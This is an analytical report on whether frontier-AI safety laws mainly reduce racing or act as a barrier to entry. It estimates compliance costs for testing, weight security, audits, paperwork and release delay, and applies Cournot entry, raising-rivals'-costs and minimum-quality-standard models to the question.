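# Safety compliance costs as a barrier to entry in AI development

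## The question: do safety rules calm the race, or only thin the field?

Several governments have passed or are debating laws that require the makers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report serious incidents. One argument for such laws is that a company that fears a rival may overtake it has a reason to cut its safety work short, and a law can prohibit this for all companies at once. The main economic argument against them is that they may keep new companies out of the market, because a large company can pay for testing teams, security and audits far more easily than a new one can.

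In a simple hypothetical case, four companies train frontier AI models, the most capable of the day. Three have large revenues, while the fourth is two years old and depends on investors' money. A new law requires every frontier developer to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release and to protect its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The fourth company works out that it needs a testing team, a more secure data centre and perhaps four extra months before it can sell anything. It cannot raise the money, so it closes. Over the following year, the other three test for longer and release their models more slowly.

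The race has become safer, but in that year the law bound the three companies that stayed and a competitor disappeared. Either change could explain the improvement. A government that wants both safe models and new companies can have both only if the improvement came from binding the companies that stayed.

The same disagreement appears in the American debate of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for regulation of all US frontier companies because it would cover even those unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him and replies that onerous rules will kill off young companies, because only rich and established ones can meet them. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a pseudonymous commentary, proposes judging rules by whether a new laboratory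 can understand its duties, budget for them and fulfil them before its capital runs out. Both sides could be right, since the same law could bind every company that stays in the race while keeping others from joining it.

### Two effects of one rule

*Racing* means that developers spend less time or money on safety than they would if no rival could overtake them. A company that moves fast but would test no longer even with the whole market to itself may be careless, but it is not racing. The dispute is hard to settle in good part because nobody can observe what developers would do without the threat of being overtaken.

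A *safety floor* is a legally binding minimum of testing, security or risk control that every covered developer must meet. Most proposals cover only developers above a certain size. Voluntary promises do not count, since a developer can drop them when a rival comes close. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks, including American state bills, the European Union's code of practice and voluntary industry commitments. All nine include four duties: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing each model's risks and reducing those risks. Nearly all also include security measures.

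The *compliance cost* is everything a developer spends or forgoes to meet the rules, including staff, tests, security, audits, legal work and delayed release. Much of it is a *fixed cost*, which does not grow with sales. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon costs about the same whether ten thousand people will use the model or a hundred million. A *variable cost*, such as the cost of investigating users' incident reports, grows with use. Fixed costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes half the revenue of a company with $100 million a year, but about 0.06% for a company with $81 billion a year, the rate at which Anthropic was earning revenue in November 2026 according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

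A *barrier to entry* is a cost or rule that keeps new firms out of a market where established firms earn profits. Critics who think a safety rule does this call it a *regulatory moat*.

The four-company case involves two effects. The *direct effect* is the fall in racing that comes from forbidding every covered developer to go below the floor, with the number of developers unchanged. Developers cut their tests because they fear rivals will do the same, and the law removes the reason for that fear. The *field-shrinking effect* is the further change in racing that comes from developers leaving, or never entering, because of the floor's cost. A formal model of the race gives each effect its own term, but a thought experiment can also separate them. Suppose the government pays the fourth company a grant equal to its compliance cost, so that it stays. Any slowdown that remains is the direct effect,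 and any slowdown that the grant reverses is the field-shrinking effect.

Neither effect is certain to be large. Safety rules set a minimum standard, but developers may keep racing on everything the rules leave out. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires evaluation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), incident reporting and cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. But Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* points out that internal research models generally fall outside the Act's scope. If companies cut corners in the laboratory before release, such rules have little direct effect on them. And if the rules drive some companies out, those that remain could compete more fiercely than before, the opposite of what critics assume.

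A slowdown may also have nothing to do with the law. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued in a September 2026 post that OpenAI and Anthropic have enough commercial reasons to slow down. They face product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and models that behave unpredictably do worse in the market. (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces much of the post.) If he is right, anyone who simply compares the industry before and after a law will credit the law with caution that customers and courts would have produced anyway.

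### The causal chain

The critics' argument, together with the worry about power that usually accompanies it, has four steps:

1. Safety rules create costs.
2. The costs reduce the number of developers.
3. Fewer developers race less.
4. Fewer developers hold more power.

Each step can fail on its own. A rule that requires what companies already do adds little cost, and there is some evidence that American legislators have settled for such rules. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A newcomer without those practices would still have to develop them. Even a substantial cost may not change the number of developers. A company that can raise billions of dollars for chips will rarely fail because it can't pay for testing, and if training already costs too much for any newcomer to enter, the rule doesn't reduce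 the number of entrants.

Having fewer developers does not necessarily reduce racing, because two evenly matched companies may worry more about each other than five unequal ones would. A company with few customers gives up little power when it closes. Power can also become more concentrated without any company leaving, if one pulls ahead of the others.

The last two steps both follow from the fall in the number of companies, and neither depends on the other. A rule could therefore drive companies out and concentrate power in the hands of the survivors while they race as hard as before, which would be the worst result. Calling a rule a moat is also different from saying that it calms the race only by thinning the field. The first claim requires only that compliance costs reduce the number of developers, while the second also requires that fewer developers race less and that the rule's direct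 effect on racing is small.

### Few firms before any federal floor

How much a safety rule could reduce the number of AI developers depends on how many the market would support without it. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), a Brookings Institution working paper, suggests that the market would support very few developers of foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many different uses. A developer has to pay for computing power, data and scarce engineers before it has any customers. The paper cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Answering one more user's question costs very little by comparison.

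The average cost per customer is then the training cost divided by the number of customers, plus the small cost of serving each one. A developer that spends $100 million on training needs $100 from each customer to recover that cost if it has one million customers, but only $1 if it has 100 million. The larger company can charge less, or earn more at the same price, and a newcomer has to reach a comparable size before its costs are competitive. This is why Vipra and Korinek count economies of scale as a barrier to entry in their own right.

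Other factors have the same effect. One model can check computer code and plan holidays, so it is cheaper for one company to serve many trades than for many companies to serve one each. The big technology companies hold much of the private data. Most of the engineers who know how to build the best models already work for the leading companies, and will want much more money to move to one that is behind. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the frontier would tend towards one or a few producers, with intense competition behind it, where smaller models and cheaper chips suffice. Their reasoning does not depend on regulation, but they add that compliance involves substantial fixed costs, so a heavier burden can entrench companies that are already large.

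The prediction has held up well. In mid-2023, before the EU enacted its AI Act and before California and New York passed their frontier laws, Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the makers of the most capable models. The same three companies lead at the end of 2026. All three released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and Google's best scored 166. In November newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

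Some commentators count only two frontier companies, but they disagree on which two. Sacks and Parekh name OpenAI and Anthropic. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, names Anthropic and Google, because he expects OpenAI to have trouble raising capital on good terms. Three seems the better count for now. Google is hard to leave out because Anthropic's newest model had to overtake one of Google's to reach first place on a different index in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A looser definition would include a few more companies, such as Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which, like the three leaders, have agreements with the US government for testing models before release.

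Some of the 2023 analysis looks less solid. No monopoly has arrived, and the premise of cheap serving is under some strain. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* observes that the computing power needed to run AI has become more expensive while the price of using AI has fallen. It puts the expected spending of OpenAI and Anthropic on data centres, chips and computing at $1.3 trillion through 2030. That sum covers running models as well as training them, so it is not comparable to the $100 million for GPT-4, but it does mean that a newcomer needs far more capital than a single training run would suggest. It is also unclear whether the leaders earn the profits that the definition of a barrier to entry presupposes. Pejic reports operating losses at both companies in the third quarter of 2026, with OpenAI's 24 times as large as Anthropic's. Some potential entrants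 may stay away simply because they see no money in AI yet, although investors who value each company at more than a trillion dollars evidently expect some.

There is more competition behind the leaders, as Vipra and Korinek expected. Many of the followers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights were released in early November. Raschka adds that the leading laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models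 they kept private, which would make the true lag longer. The lag is also longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails by six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, though some of the scores behind that comparison rest on only a few tests.

For many customers, a model several months old is good enough. In a September survey of 200 companies cited by Bloomberg Opinion, open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23 per cent a year earlier. Concentration is much higher at the frontier than in the market as a whole.

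All this happened without mandatory federal safety standards in the United States. The executive order of June 2026 only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed compulsory audits and evaluations before release, but Tam notes in *United States* that none of these proposals was law in late November. The federal government has intervened case by case instead. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) treat this episode as a poor substitute for legislation. Some states have gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report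 critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These rules may still affect which companies enter the market, but they cannot explain who leads it, because the leading companies were already in place in 2023.

A federal floor would therefore have few companies left to drive out at the very top. It might discourage followers and companies that do not exist yet. Among the followers, an American law reaches Amazon more surely than developers in China, and Amazon is unlikely to give up over the cost of testing. Start-ups that have not yet trained a model are the most exposed, and an index of existing models does not count them.

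## What safety rules cost an AI developer

Whether minimum federal safety rules would stop a start-up from entering the market depends on how much of its money it would have to spend on compliance. Compliance has six main costs, which are due at different times. Costs that recur with every model add up for a company that releases often, while costs due before the first sale are hardest on newcomers.

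| Part of the bill | When the developer pays | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests and red-teaming (another name for adversarial testing) | For each model | The number of dangers to test for |
| Protection of model weights | A large sum once, then upkeep every year | The skill of the attackers to keep out, and the number of sites |
| Independent audits | Every year or for each model | The number of duties to check |
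| Documentation and incident reports | Set-up once, then for each model and each incident | The number of models and users |
| Legal and compliance staff | Every year | The number of governments with their own rules |
| Delay of release | For each model | The income the model would have earned |

The cost of delay rises roughly in proportion to a developer's sales. The other compliance costs rise much more slowly, so they are largely fixed.

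### Testing and audits

In late 2023, while the EU was negotiating the final text of its AI Act, the non-profit The Future Society worked out what the European Parliament's draft would cost the maker of a general-purpose model. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers internal tests, outside tests and paperwork. Parliament's draft was the strictest version under negotiation, and the final Act differs from it.

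The estimate assumes that five extra employees work on each model for three months: two red-teaming specialists earning about €425,000 a year each, and three legal and operations officers earning €200,000 each. Their pay for that period comes to €362,500. The work takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. An outside evaluation adds between €101,000 and €410,000, based on interviews and the prices of comparable checks in other regulated industries. Paperwork adds a fixed €360,000.

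For a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the smallest in the analysis, compliance costs about €0.8 million in total, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. For a model trained with 10²⁶, a hundred times as many, it costs about €1.4 million, or 0.07%. The percentage falls because the investment grows 33-fold while the compliance cost less than doubles.

These percentages are probably too low. The Future Society, which used the analysis to argue for stricter requirements, included the purchase of chips in the investment, which brought the total for the largest model to nearly €2 billion. A developer that rents its chips spends far less. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* estimates that training with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, and €1.4 million is about 1.6% of that. The European Commission estimates that a training run at the AI Act's threshold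 of 10²⁵ operations costs tens of millions of euros, while The Future Society's figure is €234 million. The five employees are also in addition to the red-teaming staff that the affected companies already had, so a newcomer would have to pay for both. The figure for the largest models was a projection, since no company had yet trained one of that size.

Still, the error would have to be very large to change the picture. At ten times the estimate, compliance costs €14 million per model.

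The cost of the outside evaluation is the least certain, because academics and non-profits did most of this work in 2023 and there was no market price to base an estimate on. According to CSIS, California and New York both removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement, so developers there will have to pay for an audit every year.

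A public budget gives a rough check on the cost of testing a frontier model. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the government's pre-release tests for five companies. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that CAISI has $15 million a year and estimates that it needs at least $84 million. The larger sum is about $17 million per company, but CAISI would also use it to develop standards and monitor the field, so the tests alone should cost less. Testing a frontier model therefore seems to cost between $1 million and $20 million, although a shortage of qualified assessors could raise the price.

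### Protecting the weights

The price of security depends mostly on whom the developer has to keep out. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- Level 4 stops the standard operations of leading state-backed groups.
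- Level 5 stops top-priority attacks by the most capable states.

A small developer gets much of Level 1 from the cloud company that rents it chips, since guarded data centres and standard security tools come with the service. At Level 3 it needs elite outside teams that try to break in, a programme against insider theft, dedicated machines for the model weights, and staff with experience of state-backed hackers. Level 4 requires an audit of the code of all the hardware in the company's devices, so the cost begins to grow with the amount of equipment. Experience in nuclear power suggests that such checks can become expensive. *Automated Compliance* cites an estimate that quality-control rules account for 23% of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% of the cost of steel.

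Two published figures suggest how widely security costs can range. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade group, cites an older rule of thumb that physical security takes 1 to 1.5% of the cost of building a data centre. Assuming a very large site costs $10 billion before chips, that is $100 to $150 million. A developer that rents would pay its share through the rent. An essay from IFP puts full-scale Level 5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could already use proven technology for Level 5 centres that only run finished models. But these centres would have limited connectivity and fixed software, which rules them out for most commercial products.

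Neither figure covers the cost of moving from Level 2 to Level 3 or 4, which a realistic safety floor would require. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing Level 2 and moving towards Level 3. If she was right, a floor at Level 2 would have cost the leaders little in 2025, while a newcomer would have had to build everything from scratch.

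Security can make researchers less productive, besides requiring direct spending. Government programmes protect secrets by letting each employee see only a fragment of the work, and Thiergart warned that this would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" in an AI laboratory. It would slow a company's research, and the loss would grow with the number of researchers.

### Paperwork and lawyers

California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). To meet New York's deadline, a developer has to keep someone on call at weekends, however few users its model has.

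The Biden administration proposed a similar duty, which would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. Three industry associations called the official total much too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer.

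Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate how long compliance would take. They gave 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. This is weak evidence, as he more or less concedes, because a chatbot has no records of how long compliance took in practice. That weakness hardly matters here, since even 1,140 hours at $395 an hour, the highest outside rate he mentions, comes to about $450,000.

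The European figures come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. It estimated that, for one high-risk application, technical documentation would cost €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system (a company's written procedures for checking its own work) about €330,000. The Future Society applied these figures to every model. This probably overstates the cost for a developer with several models, because the developer can reuse the same procedures.

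Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) also criticises the impact assessment, for calculating the total cost of compliance as a fixed proportion of the AI market's value, on the assumption that every company just breaks even. A fixed proportion hides the difference between large and small firms. Intellera gives the example of a company with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue that spends about €3.4 million on AI research. Documentation and a quality management system would cost it €360,000, more than a tenth of that research budget. A company of this size doesn't train frontier models, but the example shows that even modest paperwork can burden smaller firms.

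Much larger estimates appear in the American debate, but most are for other kinds of law. California's economists estimated that new privacy rules on automated decisions would cost $835 million in the first year, but those rules could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, at a cost of at most $32,810 each. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* estimates, again using language models, that a bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Frontier safety rules apply to far fewer companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms at the frontier, so even at $50 million a year each, the total would not exceed $500 million a year.

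Ball and Ramakrishnan point to a legal cost that the official estimates leave out. Many rules apply only above a threshold of training computation, but it is unclear what counts towards it. For example, the total might or might not include a failed run that had to be restarted, or the computation used by one model to produce training data for another. Companies will have a reason to stay just under the threshold and regulators will have a reason to investigate them, so both will need lawyers.

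At The Future Society's salary figure of €200,000, ten legal and compliance officers cost €2 million a year, which is little by the industry's standards. Safety staff as a whole may also cost little relative to the rest of the business. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone who works on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If the plane holds 300 people and each costs $1 million a year, all the companies together spend $300 million a year on them.

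### The bill next to the budget

Anthropic's finances indicate roughly how much a frontier developer spends. The company told investors to expect $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second quarter of 2026, according to press reports collected in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That implies costs of about $10.3 billion for the quarter, or $41 billion a year at that rate. The figures are unaudited projections, and the costs include serving customers as well as training and research.

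The newcomer in this comparison has raised $1 billion and plans to spend it over two years, or $500 million a year. Although that is a large budget for a start-up, it is very small for a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so the full $1 billion would cover about six weeks.

Suppose both companies release two large models a year. If the published estimates are right, each company would spend a little over $3 million a year on testing and paperwork, and regular reporting to the government would bring the total to about $4 million. The earlier example used a more pessimistic figure of $50 million a year. About $32 million of that would pay for testing and paperwork at ten times The Future Society's estimate. The other $18 million, for lawyers and better security, is a guess.

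| Yearly compliance bill | Share of a large developer's costs ($41 billion) | Share of the start-up's budget ($500 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| $50 million | 0.12% | 10% |

The lower bill would not stop anyone who can raise $1 billion, but the higher one might. Over two years, the start-up would have to raise another $100 million or do a tenth less research than it had planned, and its investors would be paying for work that customers could not see. It would face the bill only if the law covered companies of its size. For a company the size of Anthropic, even the higher bill equals about ten hours of spending.

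The cost of security is the largest uncertainty. A minimum security requirement of Level 4 or 5 could cost many times $50 million, which would raise the start-up's share far above 10%. For a legislator judging whether a safety rule is a barrier to entry, the required security level matters more than anything else on the list, except possibly delay.

### The cost of waiting

A product that earns $12 billion a year brings in $1 billion a month. If a rule delays its release by one month, the developer temporarily goes without that $1 billion, which is twenty times the higher annual compliance bill.

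How much of that money the developer permanently loses depends on its customers and the competition. If a full year's sales are only delayed by a month, the developer loses a month's interest on $12 billion, about $100 million at 10% a year. If a better model will replace the product on the same date regardless, it loses the full $1 billion of that month's sales. A large developer usually has an older model on sale during the delay, however. If the new model would have raised sales from $9 billion a year to $12 billion, a month's delay costs $250 million.

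Costs continue during the hold. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at a data centre in Memphis, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026), which relays a CNBC report on SpaceX's prospectus. A developer can use idle chips to train its next model, so a hold would not waste the whole sum. But Anthropic has little profit to absorb any loss. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* puts the operating margin in Anthropic's second-quarter projection at roughly 5%, so losing five days' revenue would eliminate the quarter's profit if costs stayed the same.

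The start-up has no older model to sell. It spends about $42 million a month, so a four-month wait before its first sale uses up $167 million, a sixth of the money it has raised and more than three times the higher annual compliance bill. A start-up can run out of money during a delay, although a large developer loses more dollars.

Delay also gives developers a reason to spend more on testing. The Future Society estimates that internal tests of the largest models take five people a little over five months and cost €644,000. If a product with $12 billion in annual sales had to wait for those five people, the tests would hold up more than $5 billion in sales. A sensible developer would hire more testers. Ten people who finished in half the time would cost no more in salaries, and even a hundred would be worth paying for if they saved a few weeks. Large developers are therefore likely to spend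 well over the estimate. A start-up can't hire extra testers as easily, so it may face a longer delay.

Safety rules need not cause long delays. The four duties common to the frameworks that CSIS compared do not include a waiting period, and a developer can begin many tests before training ends. A mandatory risk assessment might add no time for a company that already does one, but a requirement for government approval before release could add months.

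A hold that applies to everyone also costs a company less than one it imposes on itself alone, because customers can't leave for a rival that has skipped the tests. IFP similarly argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if the other leaders don't do the same. But customers can still leave for developers the law doesn't cover. The best open-weight model trails the leaders by only about three months, so a longer hold might leave customers with a free model as good as anything the covered companies could sell.

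Current penalties look small compared with these sums. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart lists a maximum of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A product with $12 billion in annual revenue earns about $33 million a day. A developer that cared only about money, and feared no lawsuits or loss of reputation, would rather pay the fine than delay a release by a day. It would avoid the compliance cost of $1 billion a month by not complying. For the floor to bind the companies that stay in the race, penalties have to be closer to the income from an early release.

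### What AI could take over

Some of these costs may fall as AI improves. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that future AI systems will do much of the compliance work themselves. They could look for flaws in other models, run standard safety tests, watch for incidents and write the reports. They could also keep track of new laws, train employees and answer regulators' letters. Some frontier developers already use AI for part of their red-teaming. Much of cybersecurity should, in principle, be possible to automate too.

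Automated compliance would help small developers most, since compliance costs are largely fixed. A start-up that now needs ten compliance officers might manage with two and a software subscription. It is hard to judge how soon that will happen. Many companies already sell automated compliance, but the paper warns that they have an interest in promoting it.

Other costs would remain. An AI agent that works through a computer can't guard a data centre. Some red-teaming requires people, because its purpose is to learn what human users will try. And no software can shorten a period fixed by law, such as the paper's example of a rule that forbids developers to distribute the weights of their most advanced models for six months.

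The paper proposes that legislators write a trigger into safety laws, so that a duty takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work below a set price. This would protect newcomers from the compliance costs that are already the smallest for a start-up with $1 billion. It would do much less about the cost of strong physical security or a long wait before the start-up can sell its product. If the start-up could sell nothing for six months, it would spend $250 million in the meantime, a quarter of its money, even if an AI system did the paperwork for free.

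## How a fixed cost changes the number of firms

Economists have a standard model of how many firms a market can support. It shows how large a compliance cost has to be, relative to a newcomer's other costs, before the market loses a firm.

The model takes as given the size of the market, S, and the cost of entering it, F. All firms make the same product equally well. When n firms compete, each earns an operating profit (revenue minus the cost of serving its customers) of S/(n + 1)². S and F both cover the whole life of the business, so a firm makes money overall if its operating profit exceeds F.

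The formula goes back to the nineteenth-century French mathematician Augustin Cournot, who assumed that each firm chooses how much to sell and that the price falls as total sales, Q, rise. Suppose the price is a − bQ and each unit costs c to supply. With n firms, each does best by selling (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units at a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1) per unit. Its operating profit is the product of the two, S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b. An extra competitor takes customers from the other firms and lowers the price, so profit per firm falls quickly. A lone firm earns S/4, while each of two firms earns S/9, less than half as much.

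Firms keep entering until one more would lose money. Suppose S is $40 billion and the entry cost F is $1 billion. Five firms would each earn $1.11 billion in operating profit, enough to recover F. A sixth would reduce each firm's operating profit to $0.82 billion, which is less than F, so it stays out. Suppose a safety rule then adds a compliance cost to F.

| Number of firms | Operating profit of each | Highest compliance cost at which all of them break even |
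|---|---|---|
| Five | $1.11 billion | 11% of F |
| Four | $1.60 billion | 60% of F |
| Three | $2.50 billion | 150% of F |
| Two | $4.44 billion | 344% of F |

A compliance cost of up to 11% of F does not reduce the number of firms. Above 11% the market can support four firms, above 60% three, and above 150% two.

The effect of a compliance cost on the number of firms depends on how large it is relative to the other costs of entry. In a market with five firms and an entry cost of $1 billion, a rule that costs each firm $100 million raises the entry cost by 10%, and all five firms remain. A market one-fifth the size, with an entry cost of $200 million, would also have room for five firms without the rule, but the same $100 million would raise the entry cost by 50% and leave room for only four.

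For the start-up that has raised $1 billion, the higher compliance bill is 10% of its money, just below the 11% threshold. A four-month wait before its first sale would raise the total to about 27%. A newcomer that needs $10 billion to reach the frontier would stay far below the threshold even with both costs.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 11% threshold depends on the numbers in the example. If S were $36 billion, five firms would just break even, and any compliance cost would remove one. If S were just under $49 billion, five firms could absorb a cost of 36%. Nobody can measure S precisely in a real market. If S is equally likely to be anywhere between those two values, a compliance cost of 10% has a 28% chance of removing a firm. A small cost usually won't remove a firm, but a legislator can't count on that.

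The result also depends on how hard firms compete. Weaker competition leaves room for more firms, and a fixed cost then removes more of them. If firms sell identical products and undercut each other until nobody earns a margin, the market supports only one firm, because a second would never recover its entry cost. That firm earns S/4, or $10 billion, and could pay a compliance cost of nine times F without leaving. If firms instead secretly agree to charge the monopoly price, they share the $10 billion. The market then supports ten firms, and a compliance cost of 60% of F reduces that number to six.

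Real firms are also unequal. The weakest firm usually leaves first, and it may have so few customers that its exit doesn't change prices much. Compliance also costs a newcomer more if the established firms already have a testing team and the newcomer doesn't. In that case the model understates the barrier to entry.

A rule can also change S. Since the number of firms depends only on S divided by the total cost of entry, a rule that shrinks the market by 10% has the same effect as one that raises F by 11%. A rule that makes customers more willing to buy has the opposite effect.

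### Newcomers and incumbents

So far every firm has been deciding whether to enter. A firm already in the market has spent its $1 billion and can't recover it by leaving. Economists call such spending a *sunk cost*, and a sensible firm ignores it when deciding whether to stay.

Suppose the five firms are already in business when a new rule costs each of them $200 million. Each still expects $1.11 billion in operating profit, so it would pay any compliance cost up to that amount to stay in business. A newcomer would have to spend $1.2 billion to earn the same profit, so it won't enter even if one of the five fails. The market keeps five firms until one closes for some other reason, and then it has four. The number of firms will probably be unchanged a year after the rule takes effect.

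Sunk costs protect some incumbents less than others. A company that can sell its buildings and chips for a good price has sunk only part of its entry cost, and a company that rents its chips has sunk even less. A frontier AI developer also has to pay for a new model every few months to keep up. Each time, it compares the expected profit with the combined cost of training and compliance, much as a newcomer would. But it already has customers and test procedures, which a newcomer has to build up.

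Uncertainty about approval puts newcomers at a further disadvantage. Suppose a firm needs a regulator's approval before it can sell its product, and the regulator refuses one applicant in five. An investor who would accept a 10% return if approval were certain now needs a 37.5% return from the firms that succeed, to cover the losses on those that fail. In the entry model, a one-in-five chance of losing everything has the same effect as raising F by 25%. A chance slightly above one in ten is enough to keep the fifth firm out, even if tests and paperwork cost nothing.

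An incumbent risks less because it can pay for the application out of the profits on its existing products and keep selling them if the regulator refuses. The calculation also assumes that a refused newcomer loses everything. If it can correct the fault and apply again, it loses only the cost of the delay. Publishing clear pass marks in advance would reduce the risk further. Rules that require a developer to test and report, without waiting for permission, create almost none of this risk.

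### When a firm gains from a costly rule

An incumbent can gain from a rule even though it also pays to comply. Suppose a market has four firms and a fifth is about to enter. Without a rule, the fifth enters and each incumbent's operating profit falls to $1.11 billion. A rule that costs every firm $200 million keeps the fifth out. Each incumbent then earns $1.60 billion and pays $200 million, which leaves it with $1.40 billion, $289 million more than it would have had without the rule.

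A compliance cost of $100 million would hurt the incumbents, because the fifth firm would still enter and they would pay for compliance without getting anything in return. They gain only if the cost is above $111 million, which is enough to deter the fifth firm, and below $489 million, so that it is less than the extra profit they earn without that competitor.

The general theory comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission. The paper compares raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up and can only hope to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if the rivals stay in the market, because they sell less and the price goes up. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude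 rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

The paper models one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. A rule raises the fringe's cost of producing one more unit by k. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, the market price rises by

k / (1 + d / ((1 − m) × f))

where m is the dominant firm's market share, d measures how strongly buyers cut their purchases when the price rises, and f measures how strongly the fringe expands its output when the price rises. The dominant firm is sure to gain if its own average cost rises by less than the price. For example, let its share be 60%, d be 0.5 and f be 1. If the rule adds $9 to the fringe's cost per unit, the price rises by $4, so the dominant firm profits from any rule that costs it less than $4 per unit. If buyers would leave at the slightest price increase, it gains nothing.

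Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that the theory has traditionally dealt with variable costs. This limits what the theory implies for safety rules, since testing and paperwork are mostly fixed costs. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive for a rival to serve one more customer, so a rival that stays in the market has no reason to sell less or charge more. The incumbents therefore gain only if the cost drives a rival out or keeps one from entering, as in the example with four firms. If the cost is too small to do either, the rule is only an expense for them.

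This analysis shows when an incumbent would have a motive to support a costly rule, but not whether AI companies lobby for safety rules for that reason.

### When a floor helps competition

Research on minimum quality standards provides the opposite case. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) studies markets in which sellers know the quality of their products and buyers don't. Suppose a safe product is worth $100 to a buyer and an unsafe one $20, and half of the products are safe. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $60. If a safe product costs $70 to make, its makers lose money and leave. Only the unsafe products remain, and buyers who realise this will pay no more than $20.

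A minimum safety standard that bans unsafe products can rescue this market. With the ban in place, buyers pay up to $100, and a maker of safe products can spend $15 on compliance and still earn $15 on each sale. More firms may survive with the rule than without it, despite its cost. In the entry model, trust increases the market size, S. If compliance adds 20% to the entry cost, the market has to grow by only 8% to keep all five firms.

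Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) reaches a similar conclusion even when buyers know each product's quality. In his model, two firms first choose the quality of their products and then set prices. Higher quality costs more to develop but no more to produce, much as with software. Without a minimum standard, one firm chooses high quality and the other low quality, so that they compete less for the same buyers and both can charge more. A minimum standard forces the low-quality firm to improve its product. The high-quality firm improves too, but by less, so the two products become more alike and the firms compete harder on price. Buyers get better products at lower prices for their quality, and the high-quality firm loses profit.

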